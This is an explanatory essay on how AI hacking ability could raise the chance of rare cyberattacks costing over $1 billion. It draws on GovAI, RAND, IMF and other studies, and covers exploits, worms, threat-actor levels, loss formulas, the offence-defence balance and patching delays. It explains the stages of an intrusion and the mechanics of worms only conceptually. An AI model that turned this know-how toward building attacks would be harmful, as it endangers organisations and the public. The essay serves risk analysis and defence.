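# AI hacking capability and the risk of rare, very damaging cyber events

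## Cyberattacks and the very large losses they can cause

A cyberattack is a deliberate attempt to break into, disrupt, damage or steal from a computer system without the owner's permission. Most attacks cost their victims modest sums, but a few have cost far more. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (2026), Halstead and Righetti of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit research organisation, estimate that two attacks in 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, caused about $1 billion and $10 billion of economic damage respectively. They consider these plausibly the two most economically damaging cyberattacks ever.

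AI is relevant to such events because general-purpose models can now find flaws in real software and write code to exploit them. AI agents, which are models connected to tools so that they can carry out many-step tasks with little human direction, can also do some of the work that follows a break-in. AI companies and governments are concerned that criminals or hostile states will misuse these abilities, but it is much less clear how much damage would follow. As Halstead and Righetti point out, few published studies examine how a model's hacking ability could lead to real-world harm, so it is hard to use a high score on a hacking test to estimate the likelihood or dollar cost of that harm.

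### Flaws, exploits and patches

Suppose a company sells a program that receives invoices over the internet, and 200,000 offices install it. Because of a programmer's mistake, the program obeys certain badly formed messages as if they were commands from the office's own administrator. This mistake is a *vulnerability*, a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker can use. It does no harm until somebody writes an *exploit*, which is code that uses the vulnerability to gain access to the machine or control of it.

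Finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits take different skills, and AI models did not acquire them together. According to Halstead and Righetti, the leading models of late 2025 were already strong at finding vulnerabilities but weak at writing exploits, a weakness that shrank dramatically in 2026 with Claude Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic.

The vulnerability is a *zero-day* as long as the maker of the invoice program does not know about it. No remedy exists yet, so even the most careful office is exposed. Once someone reports it, it becomes an *n-day*, where n is the number of days the maker has known. The maker then writes a *patch*, an update that removes the flaw, and the offices install it. Both steps take time, and an attacker who could never find a zero-day can still get into every office that has not updated. Users can take a very long time to update. When Microsoft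 changed the default patching setting of Windows XP in 2004, the share of users with up-to-date systems went from 5% to 90%, according to research that Halstead and Righetti cite.

Exploits differ in how much access they give the attacker. The one in the example is powerful because it runs the attacker's commands on a distant machine with an administrator's privileges. Another might only raise the privileges of an attacker who already has an ordinary account on the machine. Attackers often chain several exploits to get the access they need. The most powerful are what GovAI calls *elite exploits*, which need no action by the victim, give high-privilege remote control, and each work on more than 10 million systems. An exploit for a program used in 200,000 offices falls well short of that.

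The *payload* is the part of the malicious software that carries out the attacker's goal. The same exploit can deliver a payload that encrypts the office's files so that the attacker can demand a ransom, or one that copies the customer list and sends it out.

Finally, the attacker might add code that makes each captured machine send the same badly formed message to every other office running the program. The result is a *worm*, malicious software that spreads from system to system without the attacker breaking into each one. Many early worms travelled by email and needed people to open an attachment, but a worm built on the invoice flaw would spread without anyone doing anything. It could reach most of the offices before the maker finished writing the patch.

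### From first access to damage

An attacker who wants one particular victim works more slowly. Say the target is a hospital that uses the invoice program. The attacker first studies the hospital from outside to learn which software it runs, who works there, and what it has left exposed. The attacker then gets in, perhaps through the exploit or through a deceptive email that gets an employee to hand over a password. The account gained this way usually has few privileges, so the attacker looks for a way to gain more, then moves from machine to machine inside the network until they can reach the patient records and the backups. Finally, the attacker copies data out or sets off a payload that locks it.

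Security specialists call this sequence the cyber kill chain. Most of the damage comes at the end, so the hospital can still avoid it if the attacker fails at an earlier stage or somebody notices the attack in time.

Much of the attack chain requires no exploit. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) listed 44 techniques for stealing research secrets from AI companies and had experts rate how feasible each was for attackers of different strength. The experts judged that even the weakest attackers could feasibly use exposed passwords, take advantage of badly configured systems and deceive employees, mainly because these methods rely on the defender's human and organisational failures. An AI model that only found software flaws would therefore speed up one part of an intrusion and leave others unchanged. Halstead and Righetti distinguish espionage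 and attacks on critical infrastructure, which demand a broad set of abilities, from destructive worms, for which the main technical obstacle is the exploit.

Organisations also pay people to attack their systems and find the weaknesses, which is called *penetration testing*. The tester goes through much the same stages as an intruder, within limits the owner has agreed to, but hands over a list of what needs fixing instead of setting off a payload. Up to that last step, the two use the same skills and often the same tools. Security researchers call the discovery of vulnerabilities dual-use because a flaw like the one in the invoice example leads to a patch if a tester finds it first and an exploit if an intruder does. An AI developer that leaves this skill in its models has to worry about who is asking for it, but training it out would also take it away from hospitals and software makers.

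### Who attacks, and with what resources

The American research organisation RAND published a widely used scale of attackers in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study of how AI companies could protect their models from theft. RAND interviewed 32 experts for the study. The scale has five levels, each describing the people, time and money behind a single operation. Halstead and Righetti classify each *threat actor* (a person, group or state that carries out cyberattacks) by the most demanding operation it can mount, and roughly estimate how many actors are at each level.

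| Level | Resources for one operation | Typical actors | Rough number of actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with limited professional expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | 1 million |
| 2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million | Well-known criminal groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, industrial spies | 100 to 1,000 |
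| 4 | 100 people from several professions, a year, up to $10 million, with state support | Some leading cyber states, such as North Korea and Iran | 10 to 50 |
| 5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | The most capable states, such as the US, China and Russia | About 5 |

The counts come from a small survey, and GovAI calls them uncertain. They also treat each state as one actor, so the bottom row understates the activity at that level. RAND cites press reports that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011 alone. The levels are thresholds along a continuum, and an actor can always work below its level. For example, states carried out both of the major attacks of 2017, but neither attack needed the resources of level 4 or 5.

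Even allowing for large errors in the estimates, actors become much rarer as their resources increase, with at least ten at level 2 for every one at level 3. Researchers use the word *uplift* for how much more an actor can do with AI than without it. Uplift that gave individual professionals the reach of a criminal group would add a great many capable attackers, though they might not use that reach to cause mass damage. The criminals behind Conficker, a 2008 worm, infected about 10 million systems but never used them for a significant attack, which Halstead and Righetti attribute to fear of prosecution.

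### Kinds of harm, and where "very large" begins

The National Research Council's *On the Nature of Cybersecurity* (2014) lists several kinds of harm from cyberattacks: crime, loss of privacy, theft of intellectual property, espionage, disruption of services, physical destruction and threats to national security. Four kinds of harm are worth distinguishing for questions about billion-dollar losses.

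Economic damage covers lost revenue, lower consumption, repair costs and insurance payouts. Theft of intellectual property moves value from one party to another, as when China stole designs for the F-35 fighter jet, and the loss may take years to appear and may be impossible to measure. Espionage may not disrupt any systems. In 2015 Chinese hackers took security-clearance data on millions of Americans from the US Office of Personnel Management, which mattered a great deal to governments but would add very little to a tally of economic losses. Physical disruption is the rarest kind of harm and the hardest to cause. The Stuxnet worm damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear facility, and Halstead and Righetti cite a statement by the CIA director of the time that the whole operation cost the attackers between $1 billion and $2 billion. The economic damage to Iran was relatively limited, though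 the geopolitical effects may have been important.

A dollar threshold therefore captures one kind of seriousness, and lawmakers and companies have chosen very different thresholds. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the first US law on the safety of frontier AI, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law covers the risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of damage to or loss of property, in a single incident. Its full text is available in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online collection of AI laws. A cyberattack counts only if the model itself acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", or has escaped the control of its developer or user. If a gang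 used a model to write a worm and its members then released the worm themselves, the attack would probably fall outside the definition, however large the loss.

OpenAI sets a much higher threshold. The version of its *Preparedness Framework* announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or "hundreds of billions of dollars" of economic damage. Halstead and Righetti put the economic threshold at more than $100 billion. OpenAI (2026) says the framework was still the foundation of its approach in May 2026.

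In 2017, WannaCry caused losses of about the Californian threshold and NotPetya about ten times that, so attacks of this size can be studied from past cases. No recorded attack has reached OpenAI's threshold, which is at least ten times NotPetya's losses, so evidence about attacks that large has to come from reasoning and scenarios. In what follows, "rare and high-impact" means a loss of $1 billion or more, and OpenAI's higher threshold is named wherever it applies. The Californian law counts property damage and GovAI also counts lost sales, but at this scale the difference is probably smaller than the uncertainty in any damage estimate.

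### Tail probability and heavy tails

The tail of the distribution of yearly cyber losses consists of the rare years with extreme losses. A *tail probability* is the probability that losses in a given period exceed some very high threshold, for instance that a worm causes more than $10 billion of damage next year. The distribution has a *heavy tail* when a few extreme events account for much of the total. Wealth is an example, since one billionaire in a stadium can own more than everyone else there combined, whereas the tallest person adds almost nothing to the crowd's total height.

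In an imaginary year with 1,000 attacks, 999 cost $100,000 each and one costs $10 billion. The single large attack makes up 99% of the total, and the average is about $10 million, which is not close to the cost of any of the attacks. Cyber losses could plausibly follow this pattern because many organisations use the same software. A worm that uses the invoice flaw could hit tens of thousands of offices on the same afternoon, whereas a burglar robs one at a time. Insurers call it a *correlated loss* when many organisations suffer losses together because they depend on the same software or supplier.

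Because losses from cyberattacks are heavy-tailed, a few years of data are a poor guide to the risk. Forecasts usually start from the *base rate*, meaning how often an event has happened per year. Suppose the chance of a billion-dollar attack in any year is one in twenty. The chance of five years without one is then about 77%. If AI doubled the yearly chance to one in ten, the chance of five years without one would still be about 59%. A doubling of the danger could therefore go unnoticed for a long time, and a single bad year could be due to chance rather than an increase in the danger.

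Changes in ordinary attacks may also be a poor guide to changes in extreme ones. If ten times as many hobbyists broke into single offices, reported incidents would rise sharply, but there might never be a billion-dollar loss. One more group able to build a fast-spreading worm would hardly change the number of attacks but could cause most of a decade's damage. Step-by-step models of the risk also separate the number of attacks from their size. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) uses separate terms for the number of actors, the attempts each makes in a year and the impact of an attack. When nine cybersecurity experts estimated how much AI would raise the model's various terms, their estimates varied especially widely for these three. It is therefore important to ask of each kind of evidence whether AI changes the number of attacks, their size, or both.

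## The argument that cheaper attacks make disasters more likely

The usual argument that AI will bring more cyber disasters starts from the cost of labour. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls for advanced AI, argues that a shortage of skilled people has been the main limit on the number of attacks and that AI is now removing it. The paper therefore expects events like the ransomware campaign that led Costa Rica to declare a national emergency in 2022 to become more frequent and larger. An increase in the number of attacks follows fairly directly from the premise, but the extra attacks might all be minor, so it doesn't follow that attacks will be larger or that a loss above $1 billion will be more likely. Splitting the yearly rate of disasters into its factors helps show what else has to be true.

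### From the number of attacks to the chance of a disaster

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) estimates AI risk from four quantities: the number of actors carrying out a given type of attack, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. The paper treats actors and attempts separately because AI could give more people an incentive to attack and, separately, could let each attacker work faster.

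Their last quantity suits a question about total damage. For a question about disasters, the relevant quantity is the share of successful attacks that cost more than some threshold x:

yearly rate of events above x = willing and capable actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × share of successes with loss above x

Here is an illustration with invented numbers, counting an attack as a disaster if it costs more than $1 billion. If 60 groups each make four serious attempts a year, there are 240 attempts. If one in 20 succeeds, there are 12 successful attacks a year. If one in 100 of those is a disaster, there are 0.12 disasters a year, or about one every eight years.

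The yearly rate of disasters differs from the probability of at least one in a year, because a year can contain two disasters and a rate can be greater than one. If disasters occur independently at a steady rate r, the chance of a year without any is exp(−r), meaning e (about 2.718) raised to the power −r. The chance of at least one is 1 − exp(−r). A rate of 0.12 gives a chance of 11%. If the rate triples to 0.36, the chance rises to 30%, slightly less than triple, because some of the additional disasters fall in years that would have had one anyway.

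Independence is a strong assumption here. Halstead and Righetti note that a first major worm could frighten everyone into better security or inspire imitators, so they model only the first attack in a year. For each of five levels of threat actor, they calculate a probability of attack, pᵢ, by multiplying the probability that actors at that level can launch a destructive worm by the probability that at least one of them is willing. The chance of at least one attack is then one minus the chance that no level attacks, or 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ). When the probabilities are small, this is almost the same as putting their sum into the exponential formula. The main difference is that their model has no separate term for the number of actors, though they write that including one might have been preferable.

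### More attackers and more attempts

AI most directly affects the first two terms. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that more people will be able to launch more attacks for less money, partly because a model can guide a beginner through work that used to take training. *A Mythos moment?* (2026), a Bank for International Settlements bulletin by Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, estimates that the computing for a full AI-run attack costs between $50 and $10,000, depending on the model.

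Low costs matter because an attacker who wants money will try anything that pays on average. If a successful attack brings in $50,000 and each attempt costs $10,000, attacking is worthwhile only if at least one attempt in five succeeds. If each attempt costs $100, one success in 500 is enough. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues more generally that attackers who can operate on a massive scale profit even with a low success rate.

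The terms of the formula therefore do not change independently. Cheap attempts are often poorly executed, so the chance of success per attempt may fall as the number of attempts rises. A thousand attempts that each succeed one time in 500 produce two successes on average, while 20 attempts that each succeed one time in five produce four. An estimate that raised the number of attempts without lowering the success rate would then overstate the danger.

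AI also does not necessarily increase the number of attacks by every kind of actor. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, the companion to Murray and colleagues' paper, defines "volume uplift" as actors times attempts with AI, divided by the same product without AI. The estimated ratio is generally above one, but it is below one for espionage by the most capable states using the best AI of the time.

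### Attacks that do more damage

AI could also make successful attacks more damaging without making them more frequent. If the share that cost more than $1 billion rose from 1 in 100 to 2.5 in 100, the 12 successes a year in the example would produce an average of 0.30 disasters a year, a 26% chance of at least one. An increase to 30 successes a year at the old share would create the same risk. Incident counts would rise to two and a half times their old level in the second case but stay the same in the first.

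The share can rise if attackers choose larger victims. The companion paper uses "target uplift" for the extent to which AI lets an attacker who used to hit small organisations move on to larger and richer ones, which may also have better defences. The share can also rise if exploits are more powerful. Halstead and Righetti explain that NotPetya had the highest level of privileges on the machines it infected, so it could damage both the user's files and the parts of the disk a computer needs to start up. This made many of the machines difficult or impossible to restore. A worm with fewer privileges could have reached just as many computers and cost their owners much less.

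### One flaw, many victims

The remaining way losses could grow larger depends on how the victims are connected. Suppose 10,000 firms each have a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million to a cyberattack. If they all use different software and their losses are independent, about 100 firms would lose a total of about $100 million in a typical year. A total of $1 billion would require 1,000 firms to have losses in the same year, which is practically impossible.

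Now suppose that all 10,000 firms run the same program, and that each year there is a 1% chance that somebody uses a flaw in it to attack them all. Each firm faces the same risk as before, and their combined loss still averages $100 million a year. But the loss now comes as a single $10 billion event about once a century. In this way, correlated loss produces a heavy tail without changing the average. If AI doubled the chance that an attacker finds and uses the shared flaw, it would double the chance of the $10 billion event.

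The IMF's *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks* (2026) applies this reasoning to banks and payment networks, which rely on the same software, cloud services and data networks. By cutting the time and cost of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, AI makes it more likely that attackers will find and target weaknesses in several widely used systems at once. NotPetya's makers exploited this kind of dependence without AI. They got in through an accounting program that 80% of Ukrainian firms used, and the worm then spread through the networks of any company with a computer running the program, including the shipping company Maersk.

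Shared software also weakens the incentive to fix flaws. Aldasoro and colleagues note that a firm that finds and reports a vulnerability in common code gets only part of the benefit, because everyone else who uses the code also becomes safer. Firms may therefore search for flaws less than would be best for the system as a whole.

AI can make these dependencies more dangerous without creating them. Analysts from the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter took roughly this position at a meeting of actuaries, according to the Casualty Actuarial Society's *AI Generates Single Point of Failure Rethink*. They said AI alone does not produce the *single points of failure* that usually concern insurers, which are components whose breakdown would halt many businesses that depend on them, but they expected it to make cyber events more frequent and more severe. The society's *Does Project Glasswing Expose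 P&C Industry's Glass Jaw?* suggests that actuaries reconsider their assumptions about how often such events occur, particularly where many firms depend on one cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services or Microsoft Azure.

### If the added attacks are small

The simplest objection is that cheap attacks may mostly be small. If successful attacks increased tenfold and none of the additional ones caused a loss above $1 billion, the share of successful attacks that were disasters would fall to a tenth of its old value, but disasters would happen as often as before. The table shows this case alongside the earlier ones.

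| Invented case | Successful attacks a year | Share above $1 billion | Disasters a year | Chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 12 | 1 in 100 | 0.12 | 11% |
| Three times as many attacks, same mix | 36 | 1 in 100 | 0.36 | 30% |
| Same number, more damaging attacks | 12 | 2.5 in 100 | 0.30 | 26% |
| Ten times as many, all added ones small | 120 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.12 | 11% |

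Many of the added attacks are likely to be small. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, which is mainly about organisations that lag behind in security, predicts that AI will make many of them viable targets when they were previously not worth an attacker's time. Such organisations usually have little to steal or extort. An attack on one could still matter if a larger company relied on it, but most attacks on small victims would add to total losses without adding to the number of rare, very damaging events.

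Discussions of cyber risk often confuse the total losses from attacks with the risk of a single very large loss. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one anonymous participant argued that attacks involving AI already cost far more than $20 billion a year worldwide, the study's threshold for catastrophic harm. Even if that is right, a total of $20 billion could consist of 200,000 losses of $100,000 each rather than one disaster.

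For this reason it is better to apply the formula to each kind of actor separately and add up the results. Suppose AI enabled hobbyists to carry out 10,000 more successful attacks a year, of which one in ten million became a disaster. They would add 0.001 to the expected number of disasters per year. A single new group that carried out one successful attack a year, with a 1 in 20 chance of disaster, would add 0.05, fifty times as much. How much AI raises the risk therefore depends heavily on which actors it helps and what they want.

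### Restraint and accident

Criminals who want a ransom have reasons to avoid mass destruction. Negotiating with thousands of victims takes more work than negotiating with a few rich ones, and a very damaging attack attracts government attention. Halstead and Righetti report that Russia, which rarely prosecutes hackers, arrested members of the group behind the Colonial fuel pipeline attack after it caused a diplomatic incident with the United States. Another group, BlackMatter, openly avoids certain sectors for the same reason. Mass attacks have also not paid well. WannaCry's payment addresses received only about $250,000, whereas North Korean hackers used targeted operations to steal $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank and up to $1.5 billion from a cryptocurrency exchange. The exchange theft also shows that a loss can exceed $1 billion without a worm, although stolen money is a transfer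 and does not count as economic damage in the way ruined computers do.

If attackers' restraint is limiting losses, those losses could rise quickly once someone less restrained gains the same abilities. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses the term "cyberattack overhangs" for devastating attacks that attackers could already carry out despite existing defences but have chosen not to.

Halstead and Righetti asked a small group of experts and forecasters how likely it was that at least one actor at each capability level would launch a data-damaging worm (one that wipes, encrypts or corrupts files) within a year if it could. For hobbyists, the median answers were 90% among experts and 99% among forecasters. For the most capable states, they were 35% and 5%. Since the actors able to carry out such an attack are mostly unwilling, AI would be most dangerous if it enabled the more willing actors, who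 mostly lack the ability.

The estimates for criminal and terrorist groups varied far more. Halstead and Righetti put these groups' willingness at 4%, the median expert at 60% and the median forecaster at 90%. Only four experts answered this part of the survey, so the exact numbers deserve little weight, but informed people disagreed strikingly about organisations that already have skilled staff and money.

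History gives some support to the idea that unskilled people would use such an ability. Between 1998 and 2005, when computers were much easier to attack, individual hackers released one major worm after another. ILOVEYOU, which infected about 50 million systems in 2000, took an estimated two person-weeks to write. By 2018 the average effort behind a piece of malicious software had grown from about one person-month to ten, and major worms had become very rare, which is consistent with the argument that easier attacks make disasters more likely. This history is weaker evidence about billion-dollar losses, because the damage estimates for the early worms are unreliable and most of those worms did not destroy data. Still, it shows that some people will cause widespread disruption out of curiosity, for reputation or for no clear reason.

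Attackers can also cause more damage than they intend. The Russian hackers behind NotPetya designed it to confine the damage to Ukraine, but it spread abroad and even hit companies in Russia. Halstead and Righetti think a substantial part of its cost may have been accidental. WannaCry contained many errors and may have escaped before its makers meant to release it. AI could give similar tools to people who cannot check what they are releasing. Jiwon Lim's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes two families of AI-assisted ransomware with the same encryption flaws, which came from a model's templates. But mistakes can also reduce the damage. A researcher discovered an accidental "kill switch" in WannaCry, which stopped new encryption after seven hours.

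### The steps that remain

An attack succeeds only if every necessary step succeeds, so the effect of a new AI ability depends on whether it removes the main bottleneck. If an attack has five steps and each works half the time, the chance of getting through all five is about 3%. If AI made one of those steps certain to work, the chance would only double, to about 6%. But if four steps each work 90% of the time and the fifth works only 1% of the time, the overall chance is less than 1%. An AI model that raised the fifth step's success rate to 50% would multiply the overall chance by 50, to about 33%.

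Halstead and Righetti argue that the exploit is the bottleneck for destructive worms, and their main evidence is a natural experiment from 2017. The US National Security Agency spent nearly a year finding the vulnerability behind its EternalBlue exploit and writing the code to use it. In April 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published the exploit, which made the most difficult part of a worm available to anyone. WannaCry appeared within a month and NotPetya within about ten weeks. Halstead and Righetti's dataset contains no other major worms after 2009.

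In the same episode, only states used the leak for a major attack, although at least some individual hackers would probably have been willing. Halstead and Righetti conclude that, even with a finished exploit, building a worm was still too hard for most people in the months before victims installed the patch. EternalRocks, a worm of comparable complexity that appeared one month after the leak, is a partial exception. Its unidentified author gave it no destructive payload and withdrew it after press attention, and so seems to have had the skill to do damage but not the wish.

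This objection is weaker if AI can help with every step of an attack, not only the exploit. Aldasoro and colleagues argue that the turning point comes when a model can reliably link the steps and adapt them to a target with little human oversight, and they consider Mythos the first model to do so. AI is also unusually well suited to this work because each step produces clear feedback, such as an error message or a successful login.

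### Which terms the two sides dispute

In *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, written for the International Monetary Fund, Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) describe the risks to financial stability as "material, nonlinear, and rapidly escalating". Their concern is that AI helps people discover flaws faster, more often and more widely in a sector where many institutions depend on the same technology. It does not rest on any new kind of attack. In terms of the formula, they expect more attempts and, because of shared software, a larger share of very large losses. Because the formula multiplies these factors, if AI doubled the number of actors, the attempts per actor and the share above $1 billion, the rate in the example would rise eightfold, from 0.12 to 0.96, and the yearly chance would rise from 11% to 62%.

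Halstead and Righetti make a more specific version of the argument, which focuses on the number of capable actors. If AI enabled a quarter of individual professional hackers to develop elite exploits within three months of full-time work, the people they surveyed would expect the risk from data-damaging worms to be roughly three to five times higher. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic privately warned government officials before announcing Mythos that the model would make large-scale cyberattacks much more likely in 2026. The warning carries some weight because it came from the developer, but as reported it gives no probability and doesn't define "large-scale".

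The most thorough rejection of this view comes from James Lewis, a fellow at the Center for European Policy Analysis, in its *The Myths of Mythos*. He argues that the leading states and the best criminal groups already break into almost anything they want, so a cheaper method can add little to their success and the additional losses are "likely to be marginal". He also argues that AI will not make major powers more willing to use their most destructive options outside war, because it does not remove the unspoken political limit that restrains them. Lewis has gone further elsewhere. *AI and Cyber*, from the British defence institute RUSI, quotes his judgement that, as a matter of analysis, cyber catastrophe "remains entirely imaginary".

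Lewis's argument is convincing for states that spy on each other, but it doesn't extend to the countries and criminals that have lacked resources until now. He expects them to benefit most from Mythos-like tools and to cause a surge in cybercrime. They don't already have a high success rate, and a lone hacker faces no political restraint. Lewis replies that the resulting crime will be damaging and expensive but not an existential threat. That may well be true, but a $10 billion worm would not be an existential threat either, so he and Halstead and Righetti could all be right.

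Lim's doubts concern the share of attacks that become very large. She argues that AI has so far made familiar attacks faster and cheaper without changing their nature, and that human experts still have to direct the work and correct the code. She disagrees with Lewis about who gains most. Following the security company CrowdStrike, she names moderately resourced groups, which know enough to recognise a model's mistakes but used to lack the staff to work at scale. If she is right, most of the new capability will go to organisations that care about profit and fear arrest, whereas if Lewis is right, more of it will go to people whose behaviour is harder to predict. Her account of what AI cannot yet do will probably become outdated sooner than her point about incentives.

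Halstead was less worried in 2025. He said in Transformer's *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped* that even NotPetya's $10 billion in damage was not very much "in the grand scheme of things", and that a serious attack requires many different skills in unfamiliar environments. His later work with Righetti is largely consistent with this, but it identifies a type of attack that needs fewer of those skills.

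Other doubters think AI will help defenders enough to keep attackers' chance of success down. Williamson, the chief executive of the insurer Everest, said in Insurance Journal's *Mythos Myths* (2026) that "the good guys" have the advantage, and that hackers using AI to bring down Microsoft's Azure cloud is "way, way, way out of the tail". He reasons partly that criminals cannot build a model like Mythos themselves. But he admits they can use models that others develop, so this protects potential victims only as long as developers and governments control access. The security technologist Bruce Schneier, also speaking to Transformer in 2025, expected defenders to benefit more in the long run because they can fix the flaws they find, but he called the period before that "kind of scary".

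## Whether defenders gain as much as attackers

A software maker and a criminal can use the same AI model on the same program. Researchers call the relative ease of attack and defence the *offence-defence balance*. Halstead and Righetti define it, following Garfinkel and Dafoe's *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), as the defender's spending divided by the least an attacker must spend to reach a given level of success. Suppose a bank spends $1 million on security, and an attacker must spend at least $100,000 for an even chance of getting in. The ratio is 10. If AI cuts the attacker's cost to $50,000 and the bank changes nothing, the ratio rises to 20, meaning AI has shifted the balance towards offence.

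A shift towards offence does not necessarily mean more attacks. Halstead and Righetti imagine a case in which AI makes worms cheaper to develop for the most capable states, which have little wish to release one, while defenders use AI to find and fix critical flaws. The risk of a worm being released could then fall even though the balance between offence and defence had shifted towards attackers.

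The balance also depends on who is attacking whom. Chinese spies attacking the US government face a different problem from a ransomware gang attacking a hospital. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do, and considered how AI would affect each. He concluded that there is no single answer. A more useful question is which steps AI speeds up and for whom.

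### When both sides search harder

Garfinkel and Dafoe asked how the balance between attack and defence changes as both sides invest more, because some uses of AI in effect scale up abilities that people already have. They built simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks that use undiscovered flaws. In both models, growing investment favours attackers when investment is low and defenders once it is high enough.

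A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. A program has 100 flaws, and the attacker and the maker each have the same chance of finding any one of them. The attacker can use only the flaws that the maker missed. If the chance is 10%, the attacker finds about ten flaws, but the maker has already fixed one of those, so nine are usable. The number of usable flaws rises to 25 when the chance is 50%, then falls to nine at 90% and about one at 99%.

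The fall at the end depends on the flaws running out. Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, examined whether they do, using a formula for the rate at which searchers find new flaws in a program:

discoveries per week = C × t^(−α)

Here t is the number of weeks of searching, C is roughly the initial rate, and α (alpha) measures how quickly the next flaw becomes harder to find. α is between 2 and 4 for simple *fuzzing*, in which a computer feeds a program altered inputs until it crashes, and about 0.4 for people who hunt flaws for rewards.

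If α is above 1, the search eventually stops finding flaws, and the simple fuzzer finds almost nothing after a few months. If α is below 1, discoveries slow down but continue. Lohn and Jackson estimate C at about 6 for the human hunters, which gives roughly 100 flaws in the first year and more than 400 over ten years.

An AI that quickly finds all the flaws it can would help a software maker fix a program before selling it. A more inventive AI would keep finding flaws for years after the program was in use. Lohn and Jackson warn that this could be counterproductive, because each new flaw is one more for defenders to manage and for attackers to exploit.

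### The life of one flaw

After someone finds the flaw in the invoice program that 200,000 offices use, three things have to happen before the outcome is settled: the maker writes a patch, an attacker writes an exploit, and the offices install the patch.

Software makers usually patch flaws quickly. In the data Lohn and Jackson used, 78% of flaws already had a patch when they became public. The curve they fitted implies that half of the rest had a patch within about ten days.

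Exploits took longer to appear. Lohn and Jackson's formula implies that attackers or researchers had written one for about half of all flaws within 55 days of disclosure, and some flaws never had one. A patch can help an attacker, who can compare the program before and after the update to see what the maker changed.

Installing patches was the slowest step. For about half of the flaws, around 100 days passed before half of the affected systems were patched.

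Lohn and Jackson combined these delays for the minority of flaws that became public before a patch was ready. They multiplied the share of systems without a patch by the chance that an exploit existed. The resulting share of systems that attackers could exploit peaked at 41% after 55 days and was still 8.5% after a year.

They then changed one delay at a time. Writing patches instantly made little difference, but writing exploits instantly made the exploitable share much larger. Installing patches five times faster helped more than writing them instantly. So if AI speeds up the writing of patches and exploits equally, the two gains don't cancel out, because an attacker can use an exploit as soon as it is finished, while a patch protects nobody until users install it.

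AI can do less to speed up installation, because the delays come more from organisations than from programming. Lohn points out that updates can require restarts, that some systems can't go offline often, and that a bad update can cause great disruption. In 2024 a faulty update from CrowdStrike grounded flights and disrupted businesses in many other sectors. Administrators therefore have good reason to wait. Lohn thinks AI could help most by testing updates and working out how they will interact with an organisation's systems, which might give administrators the confidence to install them sooner. Halstead and Righetti expect policy decisions to affect installation more than AI does.

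### How long users stay exposed

The 100-day figure rests on old data, from 2008 to 2014, and patching speed varied widely between programs. Depending on the program, it took 15 to 268 days for half of users to install a patch, and 129 to 799 days for 90% to do so.

More recent figures are mostly better, though patchy. Halstead and Righetti cite Microsoft's report that 80% of the servers affected by a set of flaws in its Exchange email software in 2021 were patched within 10 days, and more than 92% within 23 days. Attackers were already using those flaws, which probably made administrators hurry. Microsoft also reported that 80% to 90% of Windows patches were in place after a month. A penetration-testing company found that the median time to fix serious flaws fell from 112 days in 2017 to 37 days in 2025.

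Based on this evidence, Halstead and Righetti think it plausible that 90% of patches for widely used software would be in place within half a month to three months. They say they lack good data on current rates, so the estimate is an informed guess.

The last 10% matters a great deal for very large attacks. If a program runs on 200 million machines, 10% is 20 million, twice the minimum reach in GovAI's definition of an elite exploit. Some of these machines will stay exposed for much longer than three months. Lohn and Jackson note that some systems may never be able to take a patch, and Lohn adds that hardware flaws may have no easy fix, or a fix that slows the machine down.

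WannaCry shows how much old software can matter. It worked only on unpatched computers with Windows 8 or earlier, and Microsoft said it knew of no infected Windows 10 users. Halstead and Righetti cite an estimate that about 400 million computers in active use still ran those versions. Patching rates for current Windows or Exchange are a poor guide to equipment whose maker has stopped issuing updates. A new exploit for that equipment could remain useful for years.

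### When exploits arrive in hours

AI could greatly shorten the delay before an exploit appears. Suppose the maker of the invoice program publishes a patch, and an exploit follows either four weeks or six hours later. Assume, as in Lohn and Jackson's model, that each office that hasn't updated has the same chance of doing so every day. The share still exposed after t days is then exp(−βt), where β is the daily rate of updating. The table shows how many of 200,000 offices are still exposed when the exploit appears.

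| Speed of installation | Exploit after four weeks | Exploit after six hours |
|---|---|---|
| Half of offices in 100 days | 165,000 | 199,700 |
| 90% of offices in three months | 98,000 | 198,700 |
| 90% of offices in half a month | 2,700 | 192,500 |

The faster exploit makes the most difference where offices patch quickly. It raises the number of exposed offices about seventyfold when installation is fastest, but only by about a fifth when installation is slow, because most of those offices would have been exposed anyway. Quick patching protected people well when exploits took weeks to write, but it would protect them much less if exploits took hours.

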